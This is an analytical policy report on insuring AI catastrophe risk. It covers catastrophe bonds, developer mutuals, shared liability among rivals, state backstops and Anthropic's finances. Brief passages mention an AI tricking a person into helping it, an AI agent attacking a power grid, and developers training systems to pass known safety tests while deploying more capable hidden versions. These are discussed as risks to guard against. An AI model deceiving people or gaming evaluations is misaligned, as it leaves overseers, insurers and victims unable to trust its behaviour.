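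The contract must also define what counts as an AI agent acting without authorization. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* finds that insurance policies have no standard definition of AI, let alone of unauthorized action by an AI agent. The wording could follow a policy that the insurer Cowbell plans to sell to small and medium-sized businesses from January 2027. It covers "AI Incidents", such as an AI system exceeding its authority or acting without a required approval, according to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*.

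That definition would fit the invented attack. If criminals had rented the same agent and told it to attack the grid, the victims would be no better off, but the definition might not fit because the agent would have done what its user asked. A reader of Reti and Weil's article raised several cases like this, including an AI that tricks a person into helping it and an attack by several AIs from different developers. A contract could avoid some of these questions by covering any attack in which an agent carried out certain steps, whoever gave the orders, but investors would charge more for the wider cover.

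Most of the evidence would be in the developer's own records. The developer would want to show that its agent acted alone when claiming on the bond, but the opposite when defending itself in court. So the investigator should be independent and have access to the records from the start.

Someone must decide how much of a loss AI caused, even though an industry loss index does not need to establish which developer was at fault. The insurance broker Marsh told Reuters that "AI is not a peril" but something that amplifies other risks (CNA, *AI advances coincide with sharp rise in cyber incidents, Marsh data shows*). Insurers would record the grid losses as claims for spoiled goods and interrupted business. If all $1.5 billion counted as AI losses, the bond would pay $500 million. If 80% were attributed to AI and the rest to the unpatched flaw, the bond would pay $200 million, and at 60% it would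 pay nothing. This judgment would be much harder than reclassifying the Kansas storm in the Mariah Re bond.

An index of insured losses could also miss growing harm, because it wouldn't count losses that insurers exclude. By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in US general liability policies, according to Bloomberg Law. And if several developers shared the bond, one with no claims against it might receive part of the money while the one responsible needed all of it. Reti and Weil accept that an index could weaken each developer's incentive to be safe, and hope the surcharge would make up for it.

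They think the most practical early design would combine two triggers. A measured event would move the money into escrow, and a court would confirm who was liable before anyone was paid. In the grid case, escrow guarantees the money is still there after six years. But victims would wait as long as they would for a court award, and investors would have $500 million tied up throughout. At a 12% coupon, investors would forgo $60 million for each year the developer kept the money without paying them. It would be better to release part of the money as advances to victims and let the court decide later who should bear the cost. California's Wildfire Fund works roughly this way.

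*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) argues that AI catastrophe bonds have not emerged because there is no accepted parametric trigger. An outage at an AI provider, for instance, may bear little relation to insurers' losses. This is probably only part of the explanation, because investors are used to buying bonds without a parametric trigger. According to Artemis, almost 78% of the catastrophe bonds sold in 2026, up to August, had an indemnity trigger. But nearly all of those bonds cover property damage. An indemnity trigger for a developer's liability would involve the slow claims and disputed causes that made Avalon Re and PG&E's bond difficult.

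### How strong is the safety incentive?

Reti and Weil consider preventing catastrophes at least as important as paying for them, so it matters a lot whether the surcharge would change what developers do. They do not say how large the surcharge would be. The table assumes that the safest developer would pay 10% and the least safe 14%, the two ends of Reti and Weil's price range. It compares the difference with the revenue of a developer that takes in $10 billion a year, which is low for the largest developers.

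| Cover per developer | Yearly saving from the best score | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $4 million | 0.04% |
| $1 billion | $40 million | 0.4% |
| $10 billion | $400 million | 4% |

At the bond size Reti and Weil propose to start with, the difference in coupon between the best and worst scores is $4 million. That is about three and a half hours of the developer's revenue, and at most 2% of what they say developers already spend on safety and compliance. If delaying a new model for more testing cost the developer 1% of one month's revenue, or $8.3 million, the coupon savings alone would not justify the delay.

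High multiples strengthen the incentive. A precaution that halves the expected loss on $100 million of cover, from 2% to 1% a year, saves investors an average of $1 million a year. If the multiple stays at 6, the developer's coupon payments fall by $6 million a year. But if the catastrophe would cause $10 billion of harm and exhaust the bond, the same precaution saves society an average of $100 million a year. The developer's coupon saving is only 6% of that benefit. Its own potential losses might add a much stronger incentive, up to the limit of its assets.

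So the surcharge would matter only if the cover were very large, and a government would probably have to require that much cover. Until one does, a published score might influence developers more through their customers and regulators than through the coupon.

Larger sums would also give developers more reason to game the score. They could train a system to pass known tests without making it safer in other situations, or submit a cautious public version while using a more capable one internally. If reported incidents raised the surcharge, developers would have a reason to report fewer. The index would need surprise tests, access to internal systems and penalties for concealment, none of which investors could impose by themselves.

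How auditors are paid is another problem, because an auditor that depends on developers for its income may hesitate to give them bad scores. Papyshev and colleagues suggest assigning auditors in rotation from an approved pool, banning them from selling other services to the same developer, and having an oversight board recheck some of their reports. These sensible rules could also apply to the Catastrophic Risk Index. They would make auditors' scores more honest, but auditors would still have to know which safeguards prevent a catastrophe. Bloomberg Law notes that Anthropic concedes developers "cannot fully control any given output or behavior".

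A bond that rewards safety has a precedent. In February 2025, North Carolina's insurer of last resort for coastal property sold a $600 million bond that encouraged measures to reduce damage before a storm. Hintze (2025), in *A Banner Year for Catastrophe Bonds*, calls it the first of its kind, after several failed attempts. But engineers know much about what helps a house survive a hurricane, and many storms have tested their advice. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that a catastrophe bond cannot replace standards, underwriting and audits. The Catastrophic Risk Index would need all three before anyone could price a bond with it.

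### No AI catastrophe bond by December 2026

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have issued a catastrophe bond for harm caused by AI. Artemis listed 48 deals for April to June 2026, a record for one quarter, and none of them covered AI liability. The private deals among them covered property catastrophes.

The market was not moving quickly toward AI catastrophe bonds. *ILS will return to the cyber conversation in time* (Evans, 2026) reports that by early September sponsors had sold no 144A cyber bonds that year, and that an executive at the modelling firm CyberCube still described AI risk as something for the future. In October, a lawyer who works on these deals said sponsors were combining familiar risks "rather than introducing entirely new perils", Mondaq reported. An academic study of AI insurance by Martin Eling also treats selling AI risk to investors as a possibility for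 later, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks*.

Some news reports about AI and catastrophe bonds are about insuring data centers. Singh's *Why insurers are turning to hedge funds* reports that insurers have considered bonds worth up to $1 billion for a data center or a group of them. These bonds would mainly cover earthquake and hurricane damage to the buildings, so they would pay nothing to people harmed by the AI systems running inside.

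Investors in cyber catastrophe bonds may already hold some AI risk. Artemis warned in April 2026 that more capable AI could change the chance of loss on these bonds by creating new ways to attack. Investors in Beazley's bonds, for example, could lose money if an AI agent caused a large enough cyberattack on Beazley's customers and their policies covered it, even if no one could prove which developer was responsible.

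## Proposals for an AI developers' mutual, shared liability and a state backstop

The AI catastrophe bonds now under discussion would initially cover a few hundred million dollars of harm. Other proposals would add a mutual, in which developers insure one another, and a government backstop for the largest losses. These proposals differ on who would have to join the mutual and what the state should get in return for the backstop.

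*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (July 2026) outlines the most complete layered funding scheme. Private insurers would pay first. A mutual owned by the frontier developers, the few companies building the most capable models, would then cover much more, perhaps with help from catastrophe bonds and a rule requiring the rest of the industry to pay what one developer cannot. The government would pay for any losses beyond that.

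*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes three tiers. Frontier developers would have to buy private liability insurance, an industry pool would cover recurring losses short of a catastrophe, and the federal government would reinsure extreme events. Trout focuses on one layer, compulsory catastrophe-only insurance for a few frontier developers. Afroze wants separate pools for AI in finance, healthcare and hiring, with both the companies that sell AI and those that use it as members. CSIS, a Washington think tank, urged Congress in September 2026 to prepare a federal layer above industry funding, modelled on nuclear insurance.

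| Design | Pays first | Pays next | Pays last | Is joining compulsory? | What the state gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI tower | Private insurers | Developers' mutual, perhaps with bonds and shared liability | Government | Left open | Security and transparency rules, perhaps premiums |
| Three tiers | Private insurers | Industry pool | Federal reinsurance | Yes, for the first tier | Safety conditions and information |
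| Narrow mandate | A mutual, or an association of insurers | – | – | Yes, for a few frontier developers | A specialist insurer that studies and limits catastrophic risk |
| Sector pools | One sector's pool, up to $50 million | All the pools, up to $500 million | Commercial reinsurers | Yes, above a certain size | Compensation without state money |
| Staged federal backstop | Each developer or its insurer | Industry pool, collected after a loss | Federal government | Left open | Industry money at risk before taxpayers' money |

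Stetler's middle tier is puzzling because recurring, moderate losses are the kind ordinary insurers handle best. If the industry pool pays only for those, a loss somewhat too large for it would fall directly on taxpayers. A pool would be more useful for larger losses, which private insurers are reluctant to cover.

Afroze's pools would help most with everyday failures of AI systems. They would include, for example, any employer that uses AI for more than 10,000 employment decisions a year and any vendor whose systems process more than 100,000 credit applications. If a diagnostic system caused $700 million of harm, the healthcare pool would pay the first $50 million, the three pools would share the next $450 million, and reinsurers would pay the remaining $200 million. But hospitals, banks and employers often rely on the same few models. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* estimates that three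 providers are behind more than 80% of deployments, so one faulty model could produce large claims on all three pools at once.

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* describes insurers owned by their members as the next plausible private step in sectors where companies use AI in similar ways. The members could bear routine losses themselves and buy reinsurance for larger ones. A pool of insurers would be harder to set up, because almost every insurer now has some customers who use AI and it is unclear which of those customers the pool should cover.

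The people and organizations behind these proposals overlap. Trout, who wrote the case for the narrow mandate, is also the lead author of *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, which has 37 authors. He and three others on that paper work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance. Some work for Anthropic and OpenAI, which would belong to the mutual, although being listed as an author does not imply agreement with every claim. Another works for Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent checks on AI systems and paid for the CSIS report. Agreement among the proposals is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among unconnected authors would be, though these ties do not make the arguments wrong.

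Nobody has used an estimate of AI losses to work out how large the layers should be. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* calls the proportions of its tower illustrative. CSIS attributes to the paper a private layer of about $500 million and an industry pool in the low tens of billions, but these figures closely resemble those of the nuclear scheme.

### A narrow mandate

Trout compares two ways of making insurance compulsory. The first would require many developers and users of AI to carry perhaps $100 million of cover for a wide range of harms, with many exclusions. Insurers would probably compete for customers by charging too little, and learn about the risk from claims as they came in. They would exclude catastrophes wherever the law allowed it.

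He prefers a requirement that applies only to frontier developers and only to specified catastrophes. Each developer would need at least $2 billion of cover, and the policy could not exclude attacks on critical infrastructure or harm from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A policy this large would give the insurer a strong reason to study the risk before anything goes wrong.

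Some evidence supports concentrating cover on catastrophes. Trout cites studies of pollution insurance suggesting that cover for small, frequent releases sometimes makes companies more careless, while cover for disasters such as leaking storage tanks tends to reduce harm. But engineers know how to stop a tank from leaking, so an insurer can demand a better tank much more confidently than it can demand a safer AI model.

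The main difficulty is finding someone to sell the policy. Insurers told Trout that they might offer a few hundred million dollars of this cover at an annual premium of about 6% to 10% of the policy limit. He expects the market to fail for cover much above $500 million. A law requiring $2 billion of cover would then stop AI development, which is not his aim.

He proposes offering developers a choice. They could form a mutual, or the government could make insurers set up a joint underwriting association, a body through which insurers share a risk that none of them wants. The association would probably charge more, so the threat of it should push developers towards the mutual.

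If five developers each bought $2 billion of cover from a new mutual at an annual premium of 6% to 10% of that amount, the mutual would collect $600 million to $1 billion a year, and a single full claim would use up two to just over three years of premiums. Trout also wants the insurer to have a high financial-strength rating, so that its members cannot push it into charging too little. A mutual with five members and no reserves might find that rating hard to get. It would probably need starting capital, reinsurance and the right to bill its members after a loss.

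### Why a mutual might regulate better

A mutual's customers own it, so they keep the savings from safety research that an ordinary insurer might lose to a competitor. They know more about their own technology than an outside insurer does, and they can lend the mutual their engineers, as nuclear companies do. They can also put pressure on a careless member, whose losses they will share.

Trout finds that nearly all the best-known cases of insurers improving safety involve mutuals. This favors a mutual, but companies that form mutuals may already care more than most about controlling their risks. He also praises American Nuclear Insurers, which is not a mutual but insures only the nuclear industry and has no competitor for the cover it sells. So specialization and lack of competition may matter as much as who owns the insurer.

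A monopoly mutual could even slow safety improvements if courts judged developers by a negligence rule. Courts often decide whether a company was careful by comparing it with the rest of its industry. Suppose five developers all test their models for one month, and a second month would prevent many accidents. If one starts testing for two months, it becomes easier to argue that the others are negligent. A mutual that insures all five could save on claims by discouraging the change. Trout acknowledges this danger and therefore favors strict liability, under which the mutual pays for an accident regardless of industry practice.

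Members could also agree to charge themselves too little, particularly if they expected the state to pay for the worst losses. They would need an outside supervisor that understood the risk well enough to notice when charges were too low.

### Why a developer's own captive would not be enough

Large companies often meet insurance requirements through a pure captive, an insurance company that covers only its parent. Trout expects Google and Microsoft to do this if the law allows it.

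If a developer with assets of $10 billion puts $2 billion into a captive insurer, the group still has $10 billion. If it then causes harm of $15 billion, at least $5 billion of that harm will still go uncompensated. The captive also gives no outsider a reason to inspect the developer, raise its premium or refuse to cover it.

A captive would be useful if the law barred the developer from withdrawing the $2 billion, because a company that spends heavily on computing might otherwise have little left when claims arrive. This is in effect Shavell's minimum asset requirement, and it does not cover harm beyond the group's assets.

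Trout's main objection is that a captive shares its parent's outlook. If a developer's founders are overconfident, or feel they must release a model before a competitor does, an insurer they control is unlikely to stop them. Captives would also take the richest companies out of any mutual, leaving smaller developers to find cover in a thin market.

A developers' mutual is legally a captive insurer, owned by a group instead of one parent, so the rule would have to be worded carefully. It would also have to stop a developer from buying a policy from an outside insurer that then passes all the risk back to the developer's own captive.

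### Making rivals pay the rest

A mutual covers its members up to an agreed limit. In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) proposes that if one frontier developer causes a catastrophe and runs out of money, the other frontier developers owe the rest. He takes the idea from state guaranty associations, which charge American insurers for the unpaid claims of an insurer that fails.

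Each company's share would depend on how risky it is. If the unpaid amount is R and company i has a risk score of rᵢ, it owes

R × rᵢ / (the sum of the scores of all the companies that must pay).

Suppose developer A causes $60 billion of harm and a court holds it fully liable. A can pay $20 billion, including insurance. Four other developers owe the remaining $40 billion.

| Developer | Risk score | Share | Owes | Able to pay | Pays |
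|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 40 | 40% | $16 billion | $100 billion | $16 billion |
| C | 30 | 30% | $12 billion | $50 billion | $12 billion |
| D | 20 | 20% | $8 billion | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| E | 10 | 10% | $4 billion | $3 billion | $3 billion |
| Total | 100 | 100% | $40 billion | – | $36 billion |

Victims receive $56 billion instead of $20 billion, but D and E are now bankrupt because of something A did. Legislators would have to decide whether B and C must also cover the missing $4 billion. The shipping clubs leave such gaps unfilled. Filling them would help victims, but the richest companies would owe more as their rivals got poorer. A real catastrophe might also reduce what all of them could pay, since customers could abandon AI products in general.

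Friedman suggests basing the scores on measures such as computing power, the size of a company's models and its revenue from AI. These are easy to measure, but they mostly reflect how big a company is. If D doubled its safety testing and changed nothing else, it would still owe 20%. Basing scores on care would require inspections and an agreed way to grade them, as would a surcharge on an AI catastrophe bond.

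The rule need not make A more careless. If the others pay only after A has exhausted its own assets, A loses $20 billion with or without them. But Friedman worries that exhausting a company's assets could destroy it when it was about to make a major advance in safety, or let a less responsible buyer acquire its staff and technology. He considers alternatives, such as having the others contribute once A has paid a fixed amount, and treating their payments as loans that A must repay. If that amount were $10 billion, A would lose only half as much at first, and the others would owe $50 billion. Exceptions for valuable companies also seem risky, because every developer facing bankruptcy would claim to be close to a breakthrough.

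### Would rivals police one another?

Friedman, in *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, argues that companies which might have to pay for one another's disasters would watch one another and share safety tools. This shared liability would not change a company's incentives to prevent its own disasters, so any gain in safety has to come from what the other companies do.

Suppose there is a 0.1% chance each year that A causes the $60 billion catastrophe, and monitoring A would halve it. B would save an average of $8 million a year, C $6 million, D $2.5 million and E $1.5 million. If monitoring costs $10 million a year, none of the four will pay for it alone, even though together they would save $18 million, and each would prefer that the others pay. If they split the cost in proportion to their risk scores, all four would save more than they spent. A mutual would be a natural way to organize this.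 Friedman points out that many of the largest American law firms, which compete fiercely, insure one another through mutuals.

Antitrust law might restrict cooperation among developers. Friedman thinks that genuine cooperation on safety would pass the usual test, in which a court weighs an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, but he would add an explicit exemption to be sure. An exemption for shared testing would be easy to defend, but one that let five companies agree on when to release new models would be much more dangerous, even though safety may require delaying a release.

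Rivals would also need to know what A is doing, probably through independent inspectors who kept its secrets. Those inspectors might fear being sued for missing a fault because, as Trout notes, courts can hold insurers liable for the safety services they provide.

If inspectors find something alarming at one developer, the liability rule alone gives its rivals no authority over it. They can only try to persuade it or publicize the problem. A shipping club, by contrast, can withdraw a member's cover, and the nuclear industry's inspectors can go to the regulator. Rivals could do more if the law required every developer to belong to the mutual and let the mutual suspend cover. This would make the mutual a powerful private regulator run by the companies it regulates.

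A start-up like E could go bankrupt because of a much larger competitor's mistake, so investors might hesitate to fund new companies. Established developers could also write safety rules that only they could afford to follow. Exempting small companies would reduce both problems, but it would also exempt those with dangerous models and give others a reason to stay just small enough to qualify.

AI developers may police each other to some extent without any new law, because a disaster at one would damage the reputation of all of them. Shared liability would give them a more direct financial reason to do so. But they would still have to divide their attention between watching rivals and trying to beat them, and a developer that expects a large profit from being first may accept a small increase in the chance of a disaster whose costs they would all share.

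### Someone has to be liable first

Liability insurance pays what the policyholder legally owes. If a court decides that a developer owes nothing, its insurer and its mutual owe nothing either. Its rivals would then have no unpaid debt to share, and a state backstop would have no insurer payments to reimburse.

The effect on incentives can be just as large. In the example above, suppose courts would hold A liable in only one of every four such catastrophes. The combined saving from monitoring A would then fall from $18 million a year to $4.5 million. That is less than monitoring costs, so monitoring would no longer be worthwhile even if the four companies split the cost. Friedman accepts that his rule would lose its effect if courts rarely held developers liable.

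Afroze's pools would avoid part of this problem. They would pay eligible victims without requiring proof of fault, then recover the money from any member that had been negligent or broken the rules. Hospitals and employers would be paying for harm that courts might never have held them liable for, so a law would have to require them to join.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* discusses changing liability law instead. The options include strict liability for certain catastrophes and channelling liability to one party, as nuclear law does. Limiting punitive damages could also make the risk easier to insure, but scholars disagree about whether society would be better off. Weil, who also co-wrote the plan for AI catastrophe bonds, would expand punitive damages. Under his approach, if an AI system caused $1 million of harm in an incident that had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $100 billion, a court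 could add about $100 million, which is the cost of the larger disaster multiplied by its probability. The developer can afford that but could never pay $100 billion. Someone would have to estimate the probability, though, and insurers would find such awards hard to predict.

Some state proposals would instead limit developers' liability. A bill in Ohio would let developers have their systems checked by a licensed private body, and would presume that they were not liable for the harms the check covered. According to CSIS, a victim could overcome this presumption only with clear and convincing evidence that the developer had engaged in intentional misconduct, misled the checkers or hidden serious risks. The bill was still in committee in August 2026. Such a presumption might encourage more checks, but the layers of funding above would pay nothing on the claims it blocked.

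### American liability law in late 2026

American courts have no general rule for deciding who must pay when an AI system causes harm. A developer trains the model, but the customer decides how to use it and what instructions to give it. Eastland (2026), in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports few precedents on how to divide responsibility between them or how careful a developer has to be. Legal experts also doubt that existing cybersecurity and product liability laws are strong enough for the federal government to hold anyone responsible for what AI agents do.

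Contracts make this more uncertain for victims because developers commonly cap what they owe their business customers, who may have much less money than the developers. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* notes that model providers will not accept open-ended liability for everything their customers do.

The Trump administration nevertheless chose to rely on existing law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House adviser David Sacks argued that liability would work better than new rules. On October 9, the administration's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, warned developers to disclose incidents immediately and "remedy any and all harm", or face unspecified consequences.

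About five weeks later, the task force changed its approach. At a White House meeting on November 12, its officials urged federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for the next 12 months, and possibly longer, so that AI companies would be more willing to report serious cyber incidents. Eastland (2026), in *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*, attributes this account to an administration official who asked not to be named.

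The recommendation concerns action by agencies, and Eastland does not describe it as limiting private lawsuits. Victims could presumably still sue, so the recommendation should have little direct effect on what a mutual or an insurer would owe. It might even help insurers, who badly need information about incidents. CSIS recommends a similar arrangement, modelled on aviation, that gives companies some protection from enforcement if they report problems. But insurers would learn little if agencies did not share the reports, and companies protected from enforcement would have one less reason to prevent incidents.

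Congress has paid more attention to inspecting developers than to compensating their victims. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July 2026, would make the largest developers hire licensed auditors, according to AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. Audits could help insurers set premiums, but they do not determine who owes what after an accident.

### For and against a state backstop

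Supporters of a backstop say that private insurers will sell more cover if their losses are capped. The government will probably have to help after a disaster anyway. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that the government cannot credibly promise not to, so it should agree terms beforehand. In return, it could demand security measures and transparency, and perhaps charge a premium. It could also give insurers something no private evaluator could produce, summary scores from classified tests, such as tests of whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon.

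The same report warns that a catastrophe with only about $100 billion of direct damage could cost the American economy several trillion dollars over five years, partly because insurers would suddenly withdraw. Insurers did withdraw from terrorism coverage after September 11, but the estimate is speculative and comes from people with an interest in a larger market for AI insurance.

Opponents say that a state backstop subsidizes the risk. Whether it subsidizes developers or their victims depends on how much the developer must pay first. Suppose the state agrees to pay losses between $20 billion and $120 billion, and there is a 0.1% chance each year of a loss that uses the whole amount. The promise costs taxpayers an average of $100 million a year. If the developer has $20 billion and must pay all of it first, it loses everything with or without the state's help, and the benefit goes to victims.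 If the law also caps the developer's liability at $5 billion, the developer keeps the other $15 billion. The cap is worth an average of $15 million a year to the developer, which then has much less to lose from an accident.

Even without a cap, a backstop might increase risky activity, because the public and politicians may tolerate more danger if they know victims will be paid. Charging developers for the backstop would help only if careful developers paid less. The American oil spill fund, for example, relies mainly on a fixed tax per barrel. Trout expects a fund financed by a flat levy like this to do nothing for safety unless strict regulation accompanies it.

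CSIS wants Congress to prepare a backstop but delay putting it into effect. Incident reports and a national map of the AI losses that insurers exclude would come first. This would avoid promising public money before anyone knows what it is for. But a catastrophe could happen during the wait. Developers might also take more risks because they assume that a government that had prepared a rescue would carry it out.

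The law would have to define an AI catastrophe in advance. CSIS recommends specifying the kind of model failure, the size of loss and the official who certifies it. It warns of disputes like that of the drug company Merck, whose insurers refused to pay about $1.4 billion after the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack because they considered it an act of war. The parties settled in January 2024, a day before a hearing at New Jersey's highest court. Even a careful definition could fail to cover some events, such as an attack by criminals using a model that worked as intended.

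The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think fears about insuring AI are exaggerated. They point out that existing policies pay some AI claims, and they expect a specialist market to grow as it did for cyber risk. CSIS replies that if they are right, the backstop would never pay out and would cost nothing. However, a free guarantee can change how companies behave even if nobody claims on it. Abraham and Sharkey's evidence is also mostly about ordinary claims, and insurers in the cyber market they use as a model still exclude some of the worst attacks.

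The state has less leverage over AI developers than Congress had over nuclear utilities in 1957. The utilities said they would probably not build reactors without protection, so Congress could offer something they needed. AI developers are already building their most powerful systems without catastrophe cover, so they have little reason to accept strict conditions in exchange for a state guarantee. A requirement to carry billions of dollars of insurance would change that, because developers would then need the state's help to find a willing seller.

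## How much money the layers could hold for AI

The proposals for AI mostly don't specify the size of each layer. Late-2026 figures allow a rough estimate, because Anthropic had to publish its accounts before selling shares to the public in November.

### The developer's own money

On June 30, 2026, Anthropic had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments, according to Mint's *Anthropic has more cash than Nvidia and Apple combined*. The total of $131.7 billion barely changed over the next three months. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* notes that only two non-bank companies, Google and Berkshire Hathaway, had more in June.

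Anthropic added substantially to its funds by selling 956 million shares at $83 each, and it planned to place another $26 billion worth with companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Its founders also sold about $1.9 billion of their own shares, but the company receives nothing from sales by existing shareholders, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

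| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Cash and short-term investments at the end of September | $132 billion |
| New shares: 956 million × $83 | $79.3 billion |
| Private placement | $26 billion |
| Total, before fees and later spending | $237.3 billion |
| Payments due within 12 months under existing contracts | $70 billion |
| Left if no other money came in or went out | $167.3 billion |

On these figures, Anthropic could pay for a $100 billion disaster out of its own cash, which very few companies could do. But that cash is not pledged as collateral for victims, and Anthropic raised it mainly to spend on computing power.

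Anthropic has committed to spend far more on computing than it holds in cash. The newsletter thezvi put these commitments at roughly $800 billion, and Muppidi and Hirsch (2026), in *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement*, cited a New York Times tally of up to $807 billion. An amended filing then raised the figure to about $895 billion, almost seven times the cash Anthropic had in September, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. That figure excludes a further $125 billion to $150 billion that Anthropic plans to spend on Google's chips.

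Anthropic could avoid some of these bills. For example, from 2027 it can cancel one deal with SpaceX with 90 days' notice. But it owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft a combined $252 billion for cloud computing whether or not it uses the capacity.

In an ordinary year, revenue would cover much of what Anthropic has to pay. Its revenue was running at $81 billion a year by the end of October, according to *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $81 billion offering* (2026). After a disaster, customers might leave, and many can stop paying at any time. Five customers provided about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. If those five left, Anthropic would lose roughly $20 billion a year, while most of its computing bills would stay the same.

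If the company then went bankrupt, its suppliers would compete with victims for the cash. Suppose it had $200 billion left, victims were owed $100 billion, and suppliers claimed $300 billion for broken contracts. In an American bankruptcy, creditors without security generally share what is left in proportion to their claims, so victims would receive

$200 billion × 100 / (100 + 300) = $50 billion.

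Victims would get half of what they were owed, even though the company had twice that much in the bank. Lenders with security over particular assets would be paid from those assets first, which could leave victims with less.

Borrowing would also become harder. Anthropic can pay some of its lease bills by issuing up to $42 billion of convertible notes (debt that can turn into shares) to the chipmaker Broadcom. According to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*, the interest rate rises from 9% to 13% if Anthropic fails to meet certain revenue conditions. A disaster that drove customers away could trigger that increase while victims were filing claims.

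Anthropic's market value was about $1.3 trillion after its first day of trading, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*. Victims of a disaster could not collect that much, because the share price could fall just when they made their claims. If it fell by 90%, the whole company would be worth $130 billion, and it could raise only part of that by selling new shares. But shareholders would have lost more than $1 trillion, so they have a much stronger reason to want the company to be safe than its cash alone suggests.

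### Turning cash into collateral

A law could require a developer to put part of its cash into an account that only victims could draw on. Anthropic could afford this. Its junior debt seemed to yield about 8.5%, according to thezvi. If Anthropic borrowed at that rate to fund a $10 billion account, and the account earned 4%, the net cost would be $450 million a year, or about 0.6% of its annual revenue at October's rate.

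A catastrophe bond of the same size would cost $1 billion to $1.4 billion a year at the prices Reti and Weil assume. Investors would bear the loss on the bond, whereas Anthropic would bear the loss on its own collateral account. Collateral therefore has an advantage if the aim is to keep the developer careful.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh the interests of people affected by its conduct as well as those of shareholders. This might make it easier for them to justify such an account, but it does not require them to open one.

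A developer with $5 billion in cash would find the same rule much harder to meet. A $2 billion account would take 40% of that cash, and the developer could not fund a $10 billion account. Yet a company of that size can build a powerful model. Anthropic took in $4.6 billion in 2025 and spent $7.3 billion on computing capacity.

Regulators could require less collateral from poorer companies, but those companies' victims would need it most. Requiring the same amount from every company would keep smaller developers out of the market, as Shavell warned.

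### What insurers sell today

Insurers currently offer far less than these sums. Dedicated AI policies cover at most about $50 million. By October 2025, OpenAI had arranged about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, which cites the Financial Times. OpenAI was considering paying legal claims out of the roughly $60 billion it had received from investors. Anthropic was already using its own resources to help fund a $1.5 billion settlement, five times OpenAI's cover.

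*Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that businesses using AI agents could buy billions of dollars of cover by 2030 if insurers first build shared systems for collecting incident data, testing models and setting standards. The forecast concerns users of AI more than developers of the most capable models.

Insurers already bear more AI risk than the policy limits suggest. The broker Aon estimates that over 90% of the AI risk they cover is "silent", which means it sits in ordinary policies that neither mention AI nor exclude it, as Hindustan Times reports. Suppose one faulty model caused losses at 2,000 companies, each with $50 million of ordinary liability cover that applied. Insurers would owe up to

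2,000 × $50 million = $100 billion.

According to AI Central, Aon's Kevin Kalinich thinks insurers could absorb a $500 million loss at one company, but he described losses at many companies at once as "systemic, correlated, aggregated risk". A low limit on each policy does not protect an insurer if thousands of its policies pay out together.

Insurers have therefore prepared to exclude AI. In January 2026, a unit of the data company Verisk published standard wording for general liability policies. One form excludes physical injuries caused by generative AI, as well as defamation and similar harms. Another excludes only defamation and similar harms, so it would leave cover for injuries caused by an AI-controlled machine in place. Verisk is considering further exclusions for AI agents.

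By mid-2026, insurers had filed exclusions for generative AI in 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law. By April, state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI damages, according to The Information, as cited by CSIS.

Insurers may not be using every AI exclusion that regulators have approved. The insurer AIG told a regulator that it had no plans to implement the exclusions it had requested, and Bloomberg Law describes the rollout of such exclusions so far as limited. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has told insurers that if they exclude AI, it will recommend other insurers to its clients. For now, the filings are better evidence of how quickly insurers could withdraw cover after a disaster than of how much they have already withdrawn.

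RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) examined AI incidents, American lawsuits, state laws and insurers' filings. Misinformation was the most common kind of incident, and lawsuits were concentrated on intellectual property. The report identifies five ways AI could cause losses to build up across several kinds of insurance at once.

RAND's findings suggest that insurers are gaining experience with the wrong kind of losses for a catastrophe layer. They could handle a hundred claims over false answers or copied text and still learn little about the chance that an AI agent disables a power grid. When insurers raise their limits for everyday claims, they may not raise them for disasters.

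Anthropic warns in its filing that it may be unable to get cover for some AI liabilities "on commercially reasonable terms, or at all", National Law Review reports. Companies selling shares routinely list everything that might go wrong, as the finance professor Jay Ritter told CBS News, so the warning is not a measurement of insurers' capacity, but it is consistent with the coverage limits insurers currently offer.

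### Large pools, small shares

The capital behind the outer layers is much larger than any AI coverage now on sale. Investors held $67.6 billion of catastrophe bonds by late November 2026. American property and casualty insurers had a combined surplus of $1.08 trillion at the end of 2024, and reinsurers worldwide hold several hundred billion dollars of capital. Adding these totals would count some money twice, because catastrophe bonds usually count as reinsurance capital.

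Nearly all of this money already covers other risks. A bond that covers Florida hurricanes cannot also pay for an AI disaster, and insurers hold their surplus for claims on every home, car and business they cover. The amount these sources have committed to one specialized risk is a more useful guide to what they could hold for AI.

| Source of money | Total | Committed to one specialized risk |
|---|---|---|
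| Catastrophe bond investors | $67.6 billion | $1.235 billion of 144A cyber bonds at the end of 2025 |
| Reinsurers | Several hundred billion dollars | Up to $3.25 billion for one shipping accident |
| Private nuclear insurers | Part of the wider insurance industry's capital | $500 million for one reactor site |

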